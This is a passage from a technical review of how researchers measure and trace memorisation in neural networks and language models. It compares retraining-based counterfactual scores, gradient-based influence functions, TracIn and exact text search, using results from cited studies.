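The most direct way to measure a passage's influence on itself, or self-influence, is to compare models trained with and without it, as counterfactual memorisation does. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, did this for image classifiers and treated the result as a measure of memorisation. Later researchers applied the method to language models, and some used gradients to estimate self-influence without retraining. A detector based on gradients can fail because the estimate is inaccurate, or because self-influence, even when measured accurately, may not match what a model can reproduce word for word.

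### Retraining on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang's score for a training image is the probability that a model gives the image its assigned label after training on the full dataset, minus the probability after training without that image. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture mislabelled as a chair. The score is high because a model can learn the wrong label by training on the picture, but not from the rest of the data. An ordinary cat picture scores close to zero because the model can learn its label from other cat pictures.

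Computing this for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, since each image needs its own retrained models. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70% of the images. About 70% of the models were trained on each image and 30% were not, so the same models could be used to score every image. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, about 32% of images scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual images and errors.

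Zhang and colleagues adapted this score to text as counterfactual memorisation, and estimated it on about two million documents from each of three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B:en (English Wikipedia). The estimates were repeatable, as document rankings from separate sets of models agreed closely once each set had about 96 models.

The highest scores went to text in capital letters, tables, lists and multilingual documents. An all-capitals announcement from the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65, and a recipe for pork and noodle soup scored 0.58. News reports of specific events tended to come next. Two automated articles about stock options, nearly identical apart from the company and the figures, scored just under 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because the models could not learn them even when trained on them. Retraining therefore avoids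 a flaw of the gradient score, because that score can be largest for text that the model has failed to learn.

Among the about 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, scores tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Verbatim reproduction, by contrast, increases with duplication. According to a survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models trained on data with the duplicates left in generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on de-duplicated data.

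The absolute scores probably don't carry over to today's large models. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes over the data, and their models began to overfit after about five. Scores grew throughout training.

### Replacing retraining with gradients

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, used the influence function to estimate self-influence from a single trained model. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small Transformer, to judge the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and to sort questions by topic. These models output only a label, so "memorised" here means that the model has memorised a text's label, not that it can recite the text.

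Their score estimates how much an example's own label would lose in probability if the example counted slightly less in training. Because they used the probability $p$ and not its logarithm, the score equals the self-influence of the previous section multiplied by $p$. If curvature and the network's sensitivity to its weights stay fixed, it is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)^2$$

This quantity peaks at $p=1/3$ and falls towards zero at both ends. Examples that the model has failed to fit no longer dominate the ranking, but perfectly fitted ones still rank near the bottom. Eichin and colleagues measured a related quantity during training, before gradients had shrunk, and found that it was high for memorised passages.

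The top-scoring reviews were unusual for their label. Among negative reviews in the top 10%, an average of 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% for all negative reviews and 15% for the bottom 10%. One negative review in the top 10% praises a film's premise at length before complaining about its clichés.

Zheng and Jiang then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. On SST-2, removing the top 30% lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. They found the same pattern on the other two text tasks and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Feldman and Zhang had obtained similar results with scores computed by retraining, and Zheng and Jiang took the agreement as evidence that their gradient score is reliable.

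That evidence is indirect. Two different rankings could both pass the test, since removing almost any set of borderline examples may hurt a classifier more than removing random ones. The predicted effects are also small. The highest-scoring negative review had a score of 14.83. Dividing this by the 6,920 training examples gives a prediction that deleting the review would lower the probability of its label by about 0.2 percentage points. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang measured effects of 30 points or more for about a third of the images. The datasets and models differ, but the gradient scores look more useful for ranking examples than for measuring how much a model depends on them.

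### Why copies lower the score

Suppose a training set contains two copies of a passage. A model trained on neither copy predicts 40% of the passage's tokens correctly, a model trained on one predicts 90%, and a model trained on both predicts 95%. Removing either copy lowers accuracy by only 5 points because the other remains, while removing both lowers it by 55. Each copy therefore has low self-influence, even though the model learnt the passage entirely from the pair.

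Random subsets soften the effect, because they sometimes leave out both copies. Let $a_k$ be the accuracy after training on $k$ copies, and let each subset keep a share $r$ of the data. The other copy is then present with probability $r$, and the score is approximately

$$r\,(a_2-a_1)+(1-r)\,(a_1-a_0)$$

This comes to 0.19 with the 70% subsets that Feldman and Zhang used, and 0.39 with the 25% subsets that Zhang and colleagues used. A passage with no copies would score 0.50 in both cases. The score of a duplicated passage therefore depends partly on how much data the researcher leaves out.

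The gradient version has the same weakness. If a direction of weight change affects only the predictions on one passage, and the training data contains $k$ exact copies of that passage, the average curvature in that direction is $k$ times as high as with one copy. Self-influence divides by the curvature, so without damping it falls to $1/k$ of its single-copy value even if the gradient stays the same. In practice, training on more copies also tends to shrink the gradient.

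In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for a generative language model. They further trained the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on questions and answers from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The training pool had 1,000 unique records, plus 100 records in five versions each: the original answer and four near-duplicates, each with one token replaced by a random one.

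They trained 1,000 models, including each record in each model's training data with a probability of one half. For every pair of records, they then measured how much training on one reduced the loss on the other. A model trained without an original answer had only a one-in-sixteen chance of also missing all four of its near-duplicates. Most of the models trained without the original were therefore still trained on nearly all of its text.

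To measure extraction, they prompted the model with the question and compared its greedy output with the true answer. They scored the match with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Average per record | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (reduction in loss) | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU overlap with the true answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
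| Largest influence ÷ second-largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records but five times the overlap with the true answer. Ranking by self-influence would therefore put records in the wrong order for finding text that the model can reproduce. Every score came from retraining, so the problem is the definition of self-influence rather than errors in gradient approximations.

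The evidence for verbatim copying is weaker. Meeus and colleagues describe the duplicated records as "(near-)extractable", but their average BLEU of 0.363 is far from an exact match, and the standard deviation was almost as large as the average. The near-duplicates were also artificial, and the training pool was tiny compared with those used in pretraining.

Meeus and colleagues propose an alternative, the ratio in the last row of the table, called the Top-1 Influence Margin. A unique record depends mainly on itself, so its largest influence far exceeds the next, while a record with near-duplicates depends on several records about equally, so its ratio is close to 1. They also tried the ratio on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images without adding any duplicates. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a near-duplicate whose influence on it was 0.668, the same as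 its own. The five images with the next-lowest ratios also had near-duplicates.

The margin identifies near-duplicates better than it identifies recitation. A ratio close to 1 can also mean that no training example has much influence, which is presumably why the search was restricted to images with above-median self-influence. The Gettysburg Address might fall below such a cut-off because it has many copies. The ratio also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the influence of every candidate passage on the target.

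Another remedy is to leave out all the copies together. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* describes work that trains fewer models, each without an entire subset of the data under test. To do this for the Gettysburg Address, a researcher would first have to find every document that quotes it.

### High scores without recitation

A high score also does not reliably show that a model can recite a document, because a single wrong token fails the extraction test. If a model had a 0.65 probability of getting each token right, independently of the others, its chance of getting 32 in a row would be about one in a million. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained predicted, on average, between 44% and 66% of tokens correctly on their own training text, so many high-scoring documents probably fail the extraction test.

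Some of the highest scores may also be due more to a passage's odd format than to its content. Zhang and colleagues found that documents scoring above 0.4 affected the prediction of other texts less than documents with moderate scores did. They suggest that many of these documents are low-quality text that a model can learn only by memorising and that contains little of use elsewhere.

A passage with high self-influence can be memorised in some sense even if the model never recites it. Cooper and colleagues compared training passages with unseen text and could identify book passages as memorised even when the probability of generating them was as low as $10^{-27}$, too low to extract them in any realistic number of attempts. Flagging such a passage would be a mistake only if the flag is meant to indicate verbatim reproduction.

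Researchers also use high self-influence to find errors in training data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranks handwritten digits by self-influence so that people can check the top of the list for wrong labels. The method can miss wrong labels. In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) examined 205 Natural Questions examples that experts had checked, and none of those with wrong labels was in the top 20% by self-influence. Labels that the researchers had scrambled themselves were easier to find, but the top 20% still contained only 29% of them, and the top 30% contained 94%.

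Their estimator may be part of the reason. It approximates the inverse curvature using only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so it leaves out the low-curvature directions that can dominate the full formula. Low agreement with human judgements about labels also doesn't show that the scores misrepresent what the model learnt, because the model may easily predict a wrong label without memorising it if the label resembles many others in the data.

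### Does the gradient estimate match retraining?

Doubts about the accuracy of gradient-based influence estimates come mostly from studies of image classifiers. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of removing training examples and retraining from the finished weights. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images examined.

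They also questioned the ground truth, because training the ImageNet model for two more passes with no image removed reduced the loss on one test image by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) replied that the checking procedure may cause the apparent fragility. They repeated an experiment on a small flower dataset 50 times and found no significant effect of network depth or width on accuracy. On larger image datasets, only the smallest network gave a significant correlation. The loss jumped sharply during retraining, suggesting that the network had left the minimum around which the influence function makes its estimate. This helps explain the failure, but it doesn't show what the model would have predicted without a passage.

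The same difficulty applies to the local response that Bae and colleagues proposed as the right comparison. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, uses this comparison and does not treat its scores as predictions about retraining. This is reasonable for studying which sentences shape a model's preferences, but less so for estimating counterfactual memorisation.

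Most of these comparisons concern the influence of training examples on other examples, which could be harder to estimate than self-influence. In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) tested self-influence directly. They trained many fully connected networks, all far simpler than a language model, with and without particular examples. Influence functions and TracIn both tracked the measured differences less well than a third method, which replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions can be calculated without training.

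Self-influence appears to be repeatable. When Bejan and colleagues changed the batch size, data order and initialisation of Transformer models, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.73 to 0.95. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.63 for models that differed in size or type of attention. A ranking must be repeatable to be useful for flagging passages, but it can be repeatable and still be wrong.

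Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse curvature, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence functions, because a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. Grosse and colleagues reported better results, but these came from comparisons with the local response.

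Checking self-influence directly in a generative model takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 to measure the effects of deleting just 50 examples from the fine-tuning data of GPT-2 small, because random variation between runs would otherwise hide the differences. It measured those effects only on texts other than the deleted examples. None of these studies compared gradient-based self-influence with retraining in a generative language model.

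Leaving out layers to save computation may also cause memorised examples to be missed. To reduce the computation their own method needed, Feldman and Zhang tried training the network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This version failed completely to detect memorised examples, which suggests that most memorisation happens in earlier layers. Epifano and colleagues calculated gradients for the last layer alone, and Zheng and Jiang fine-tuned only the last two of DistilBERT's six Transformer layers along with its output layer.

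## Can influence scores trace a recited passage back to its source?

Self-influence scores a passage the researcher already has, but tracing must find the source of a model's output. When a model recites a famous passage, influence functions can trace it to documents that contain it. However, documents that influenced an answer that copies nothing can score higher than the sources of a recited passage, so a high score alone does not reveal recitation. Text search is usually better at finding a verbatim source.

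### From a query to a ranked list

Grosse and colleagues begin with a query made up of a prompt and a completion. For the Gettysburg Address, the prompt is the first two sentences and the completion is the next three. They apply the general influence formula to the completion's log-probability, multiplying its gradient by the damped inverse curvature matrix, approximated with EK-FAC, to get a vector $v$. They then compare $v$ with the gradient of each 512-token training sequence to get that sequence's score.

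Sorting by this score puts the sequences that most increase the probability of the completion at the top. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences under EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those ranked highest by plain gradient dot products had no noticeable connection to it.

Most of the computation goes into the training sequences' gradients, which a simple implementation would recompute for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of reducing this computation.

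Word-overlap filtering limits gradient computation to the 10,000 sequences that share the most distinctive tokens with the query. A shared token that occurs in $n$ of the $C$ sequences in the corpus adds $\log\left(1+\frac{C-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$ to a sequence's overlap score. In a corpus of a million sequences, a token found in 100 of them adds 9.2, while one found in half adds only 0.69. The filter works well for verbatim copies but misses sources that express a similar idea in different words.

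Query batching computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries. This requires keeping every query's vector $v$ in memory, and each vector has as many entries as the weights under study. To save memory, a rank-32 approximation, which is a sum of 32 outer products, replaces each layer's part of $v$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this takes about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million, and the scores hardly change. Most scans in the study covered at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, only a fraction of the corpus.

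### Six famous passages

To check that influence functions could detect memorisation, Grosse and colleagues chose six famous passages or quotations that their AI assistant could complete, and scanned unfiltered training data for each. The top results always contained the exact words, and all of the top 100 sequences contained near-identical passages. The same thing happened at every model size they tried, up to 52 billion parameters.

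The method therefore finds clear cases. The experiment gives no false-positive rate because it included no matching set of clean texts. Finding all six passages is also weak evidence of reliability, since a method that found only 60% of such passages would still find all six about 5% of the time.

The choice of passages also made the task easier. If the top 100 results all contain the passage, the scanned part of the corpus must hold at least 100 near-copies of it. These passages are examples of recitation, and a partial search is almost certain to find some of the copies. A scan of 1% of a corpus has a 99% chance of including at least one of 500 copies of a speech, but only a 1% chance of including the forum post about the bicycle seatpost, which occurs once. Word-overlap filtering would suit the post better, because counting shared words takes little enough compute to cover far more text.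 The scans also leave out the attention layers.

The size of the scores is harder to interpret than their order. At a score of 1, one more copy of the training sequence should multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, a predicted increase of 57%. The top sequence for the opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* scored 0.009, a predicted increase of less than 1%. The speech's completion is about five times as long, but that explains only part of the fiftyfold difference. The model may also predict the Tolstoy line so well that little gradient remains.

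In another query, the assistant explained why trading harmlessness for helpfulness would be a bad idea. The top-scoring source in the same model was a discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives, which the answer did not copy. That source scored 0.126, 14 times the score of the source of the Tolstoy line, so a threshold low enough to flag the quotation would also flag this answer. In the six-passage test, a reader could identify the recited text from the matching wording in the top results without knowing the scores.

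### Answers that copy nothing

Grosse and colleagues also looked for copying in many of the assistant's ordinary answers. They relied on word-overlap filtering, since a copied passage should share many tokens with its source. They found no clear case of a copied sentence or of a paragraph that followed a source's ideas step by step. However, they analysed smaller models that had not been fine-tuned, so they could have missed some copying by the larger model that wrote the answers.

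Influence on these answers was spread over many sequences. Among the 500 highest scores in a scan of 5 million sequences, the number above a given threshold fell roughly as a power of that threshold, so a few sequences scored far higher than the rest. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences supplied 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Yet no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries whose distributions the researchers plotted. Because a completion's log-probability is typically much larger in magnitude, they concluded that the model had learnt each of these completions from many examples.

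A wide spread does not rule out recitation, however. The top source for the Gettysburg Address also scored below 1, and at least 99 other sequences contained nearly the same text. One would expect a single dominant source mainly in cases of recollection, such as the forum post, and the six-passage test included no such cases.

The layers where influence is concentrated don't reliably indicate memorisation either. Influence tended to be concentrated in the upper layers for both memorised quotations and simple factual completions. For queries involving translation, mathematics or programming, more of it was in the middle layers.

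### Why the wrong source can come first

A passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a few tokens with very large gradients can dominate the score. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, found that existing methods kept returning training passages that contained such tokens, even when retraining without them showed little or no real effect. Their adjusted influence function scales each token's gradient to the same length before adding them up, and then scales the total:

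$$\text{score}(z)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}A\Big(\sum_j A(\nabla \ell_j)\Big),\qquad A(v)=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the query and $\ell_j$ is the loss on the $j$-th token of the training passage. The formula uses no curvature matrix.

Researchers tested a tracing method by training language models on biographies of invented people and then asking for details such as a person's phone number. When the model answered correctly, the method had to rank that person's biography first. In a harder version, the training text gave only clues, such as the festival on which a person was born, and the model had to work out the date.

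| Share of correct answers traced to the right source | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Details stated in the training text: EK-FAC | 9.3% | 25.9% |
| Details stated in the training text: adjusted | 95.6% | 78.8% |
| Details the model had to infer: EK-FAC | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Details the model had to infer: adjusted | 50.0% | 13.3% |

For the stated details, retraining without individual biographies confirmed the expected source. Liu and Yang acknowledge that text search would also do well on this version, because the answers repeat the training text exactly. In the harder version, where search has less text to match, the adjustment helped the Qwen model only slightly.

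In another experiment, which comes closer to tracing recited text, they trained a Qwen1.5 model with about 460 million parameters on 100 sequences of 256 tokens and used excerpts from them as queries. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the adjusted method when an excerpt started at the first token, where gradients tend to be largest. When excerpts started later, only EK-FAC's accuracy fell. So even with verbatim excerpts and only 100 candidates, EK-FAC did not always rank the right source first.

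Tracing also suffers from the shrinking gradients of confidently predicted tokens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the usual cross-entropy loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Suppose a source document contains a quoted speech that the model has memorised, with $p=0.999$ for each token, and commentary with $p=0.5$ for each token. The factor $1-p$ is then 500 times smaller for the quoted tokens, the ones that matter for the trace. Using the log-odds gradient removes this factor. Scaling every token's gradient to the same length also removes it, which may be one reason the adjusted method works.

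Yu and colleagues tested the change by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on invented facts. For each fact, they measured what fraction of the $N$ documents stating it appeared among each method's top $N$ results. For facts about made-up functions, EK-FAC found 70% when each fact had one document but only 45% when each had 50 differently worded documents. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and many distracting documents, plain gradient dot products found 1%. Keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

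To tidy their lists of influential sequences, Grosse and colleagues treated a sequence as spurious if almost all its influence came from a handful of tokens, though they did not know whether such cases were errors. The invented-fact experiments cast doubt on this rule, because the real evidence there was often that concentrated. However, the queries in those experiments had single-token answers, and a recited passage should match its source over many tokens.

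Influence scores also depend on word order. Grosse and colleagues wrote test sequences about an invented first president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured their influence on a query that gave the office and asked for the name. Sequences that mentioned the office before the name scored highly, even when reworded. Sequences that gave the name first scored much lower, and deleting the office from them made no difference. The same pattern appeared in translation, where one English-to-Mandarin sequence scored 0.116 and its reversed version scored 0.030. Word order should cause few problems when the model recites a passage, because the source has the same words in the same order, but influence scores could miss a source that the model has rearranged.

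Format can also produce misleading matches. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same questions with different types of answer, such as true/false, multiple choice and structured data. In models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, gradients were similar for different tasks with the same type of answer (an average cosine of about 0.4 after correcting for noise), but showed no similarity for the same task with different types. They compared fine-tuning examples without any curvature correction, so the result may not carry over to EK-FAC scans of pretraining text, but it is a reason to be cautious about matches between software licences or other documents with a standard layout.

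### Influence compared with keyword search

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages. They traced 5,415 facts by searching the entire corpus, which has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient, corrects it for curvature and scales the result to unit length. They compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by shared words and gives rare words more weight.

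| Search over all of C4 | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank of the first passage stating the fact | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Facts with such a passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the fact's probability after one training step on a retrieved passage | 0.83% | 2.11% |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the fact first appears in the top result, 0.5 if it first appears in the second, and so on. Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's prediction more. The last row somewhat favours TrackStar, because TrackStar uses gradients to choose passages, and a training step moves the weights along a passage's gradient.

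Scaling the gradients was essential. With neither scaling nor the full curvature correction, the reciprocal rank fell to 0.003, often because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked first. For very common facts, fewer of TrackStar's top results stated the fact. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model had learnt these facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training.

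Retraining offers a more independent check. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences relevant to a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They took the cases that a model learnt only when it had those sentences, and tested whether influence scores would pick the sentences out of a sample of about 5 million.

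Results varied widely by type of example. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the right pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best influence method reached 30%, while BM25, a keyword search method, reached 100%. For facts, the best figures were 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top results for facts mentioned only one of the two relevant names, for example Paris but not France.

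BM25 scored lower than the influence methods on facts, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from how Sindlinger and colleagues produced their main ranking. They subtracted each sentence's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one, which left BM25 matching little except the answer's name. BM25 did substantially better when they ranked sentences by the right answer alone, which is closer to tracing a recited passage because there is no wrong answer to subtract.

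*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* provides the best evidence that influence scores detect helpful training sentences that keyword search misses. The study set aside sentences that directly showed the grammatical pattern being tested, then removed 60,000 of the remaining sentences at a time from the training data of 67-million-parameter models and retrained the models. Removing the most influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing similar random sentences. It also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by BM25, a keyword-search method. The influential sentences had helped the models learn without sharing many words with the test examples. A recited passage is a different problem, because its source shares nearly all its words.

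### When exact search is available

If the training data is open, a search engine can find a recited passage in it directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares the output of OLMo models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of their training data. The tool took about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer of 458 tokens.

OLMoTrace is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. For each token in the model's output, the system looks up where the rest of the output would fall in this list. The longest match must be at one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single lookup finds it. The system discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps about one for every 20 tokens of output, favouring long matches with unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents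 for each remaining match. Matches cannot run past a full stop or a line break, so a recited speech would appear as a series of matching sentences.

For the Gettysburg Address, such a search would return a sample of the many documents that quote it. If a model recited the forum post, the search could find the post's only source, which a partial influence scan would probably miss. The search might also match the counting sequence, which the model can continue without copying a source. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against treating a match as the cause of an output.

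Influence functions need the text of every candidate training passage as well as the model's weights, so they still depend on open data. They also need more storage. TrackStar's index takes up 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens, while OLMoTrace uses 40 terabytes for nearly 30 times as much text.

Exact search is less reliable when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed identifiers, such as variable names, in computer code. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, the exact-search tool OLMoTrace had a reciprocal rank 30 to 45 percentage points below that of another matching method, because each new name broke a long match into short, common fragments. The same problem occurs in ordinary text, where *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* found clearly memorised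 outputs that differed from the original in punctuation and formatting by more than the paper's limit allowed.

Looser text matching can handle many such changes, so they do not by themselves justify an influence scan. Influence scores could be more useful for judging which of several matching documents the model learnt from. None of these studies tested this by removing the highest-scoring copies of a widely copied passage and retraining to see whether the model stopped reciting it. The retrained model could still learn the passage from any remaining copies, and text search is the easier way to find them all.

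## Can gradients during training predict which passages will be memorised?

Influence functions take their gradients from a finished model, where a well-fitted passage may have almost no gradient left, but the same passage can have a large gradient at an early checkpoint. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a developer who saw a model starting to memorise sensitive text could adjust the data before the memorisation became fixed. In the Pythia models, gradient measurements at early checkpoints modestly improved predictions of which passages would become extractable, compared with using the loss alone. The test covered only 128 passages per model.

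The simplest way to predict memorisation is to check which passages an early checkpoint can already recite, without computing any gradients. Biderman and colleagues tried this on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model after it had seen 23 million of its 146 million training sequences. The finished model could still reproduce 91.9% of the passages that this checkpoint could. But these were only 51.3% of the passages that the finished model could reproduce from those 23 million sequences. A gradient method would be worthwhile if it identified some of the passages that this check missed.

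### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up dot products of gradients from several checkpoints, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Each training step changes the loss on every passage, and TracIn attributes the change to the passage that the model trained on in that step. If training takes one passage at a time, these changes add up to the total fall in loss between the start and end of training. For a small step, the fall in loss on one passage from training on another is roughly the step size $\eta$ times the dot product of their gradients. For a passage paired with itself, the sum over $k$ checkpoints is

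$$\text{TracIn}(z,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_{t_i}$ are the weights at the $i$-th checkpoint. Checkpoints at which the model still fits the passage poorly dominate the sum, because a gradient 100 times as long counts 10,000 times as much. In a digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last checkpoint did. Garima and colleagues warn that scores from the final model alone could be noisy.

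TracIn also avoids the low scores that influence functions tend to give repeated text. It credits each copy with the fall in loss when the model trained on it, so the copies share the credit. However, the experiments used classifiers and a house-price model, which don't generate text, so they did not test whether high scores correlate with recitation.

### Sensitivity, update size and alignment

The TracIn formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with an optimiser such as AdamW. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. It also carries over momentum from earlier steps and shrinks every weight slightly (weight decay). *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows how to split the effect of AdamW training exactly among training examples, weights and steps. *Don't Forget!* (Eichin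 and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to memorisation in Pythia.

Let $u$ be one component of an update, such as the part due to a single passage, which AdamW subtracts from the weights. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the gradient of passage $x$, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. That component then changes the loss on $x$ by

$$-\Phi(x)^{\top}u=-\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\;\lVert u\rVert\;\cos\big(\Phi(x),u\big)$$

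The fall in a passage's loss after a small update is roughly the product of three factors: the loss's sensitivity to changes in the weights, the size of the update, and the alignment between the update and the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a sensitivity of 2, an update size of 0.01 and an alignment of 0.3, the loss falls by about 0.006, but if the alignment is −0.1, it rises by about 0.002.

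Self-alignment is the alignment between a passage and the update that comes from training on it. For a very small step of plain gradient descent it would be 1, since both vectors would point along the same gradient. It is lower in practice because AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately and because the gradient changes during the step. For example, suppose a passage has a gradient of 0.1 in each of two weights, and AdamW divides the first component by 1 and the second by 0.1. The update is then proportional to (0.1, 1), and the self-alignment is about 0.77. Alignment is a cosine, which ignores length, so a passage with a tiny gradient can still have high self-alignment.

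The decomposition is exact only for updates whose details are known. Pythia's developers released checkpoints but not the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each of 33 checkpoints. They inserted the passages under study into a batch from the end of the training data. They estimated AdamW's rescaling from 256 other sequences and left out momentum. The simulated updates consistently lowered the loss on the passages, which suggests they were reasonable, but they were not the updates made during Pythia's training.

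Exact accounting also doesn't guarantee good predictions of the effect of removing data. *ExPLAIND* tested this on image classifiers, where its scores did about as well as TracIn's and no method did well.

### Why recitation might need repetition

For each of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues chose four groups of 32 passages. Two groups were extractable according to Biderman and colleagues' published list, though Eichin's team could not reproduce part of that list. The two control groups were not extractable. The team excluded code and repetitive text, so the counting sequence would not have qualified. The table gives the results for the model with 1 billion parameters.

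| Group | Occurrences in training data | Self-alignment for most of training | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than five | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and increasingly so |
| Recollected | Up to five | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Repeated controls | More than five | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Rare controls | Up to five | About 0.18 | Near zero |

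The negative alignment means that training on other text tends to raise the loss on recited passages. Eichin and colleagues suggest that this is why recitation needs repetition. Each copy of the Gettysburg Address would lower the loss on the speech, and training on other text would raise it again until the next copy. If the model recollects the forum post about the bicycle seatpost, its recall would depend on weight directions that other updates barely change, so one occurrence could be enough.

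Repeated control passages that the model failed to memorise had near-zero alignment with other updates, so repetition alone does not produce the negative values. Rare controls also had near-zero alignment, so a lack of interference can't distinguish recollected passages from other rare text, though the recollected passages' higher self-alignment might. The study compared existing groups and did not vary how often a passage appeared.

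*Hubble* (2025) provides more direct evidence of forgetting. It inserted test passages into the training data 256 times. Memorisation rose until the insertions ended, then declined. Models given the passages only early in training also did worse on memorisation tests than those given them late. These results support the account of recitation but do not show whether a rare passage would remain memorised without repetition.

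In the 1-billion-parameter model, recited passages had the highest average sensitivity of the four groups, although their own updates were the smallest. This could happen if their gradients lie mainly in weights that have recently had large gradients, because AdamW makes smaller updates to those weights. So although the gradient of a perfectly fitted passage vanishes in theory, the gradients of passages that are merely extractable may not.

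### How accurate were the predictions?

In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages diverged by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of tokens in the memorised passages.

To test whether gradients add anything to this signal, Eichin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the 64 memorised passages from the 64 controls. It used measurements from one checkpoint at a time: the passage's loss, its sensitivity, the size of its update, and its alignment with that update, with other training text and with weight decay. They repeatedly trained the classifier on five-sixths of the passages and tested it on the rest.

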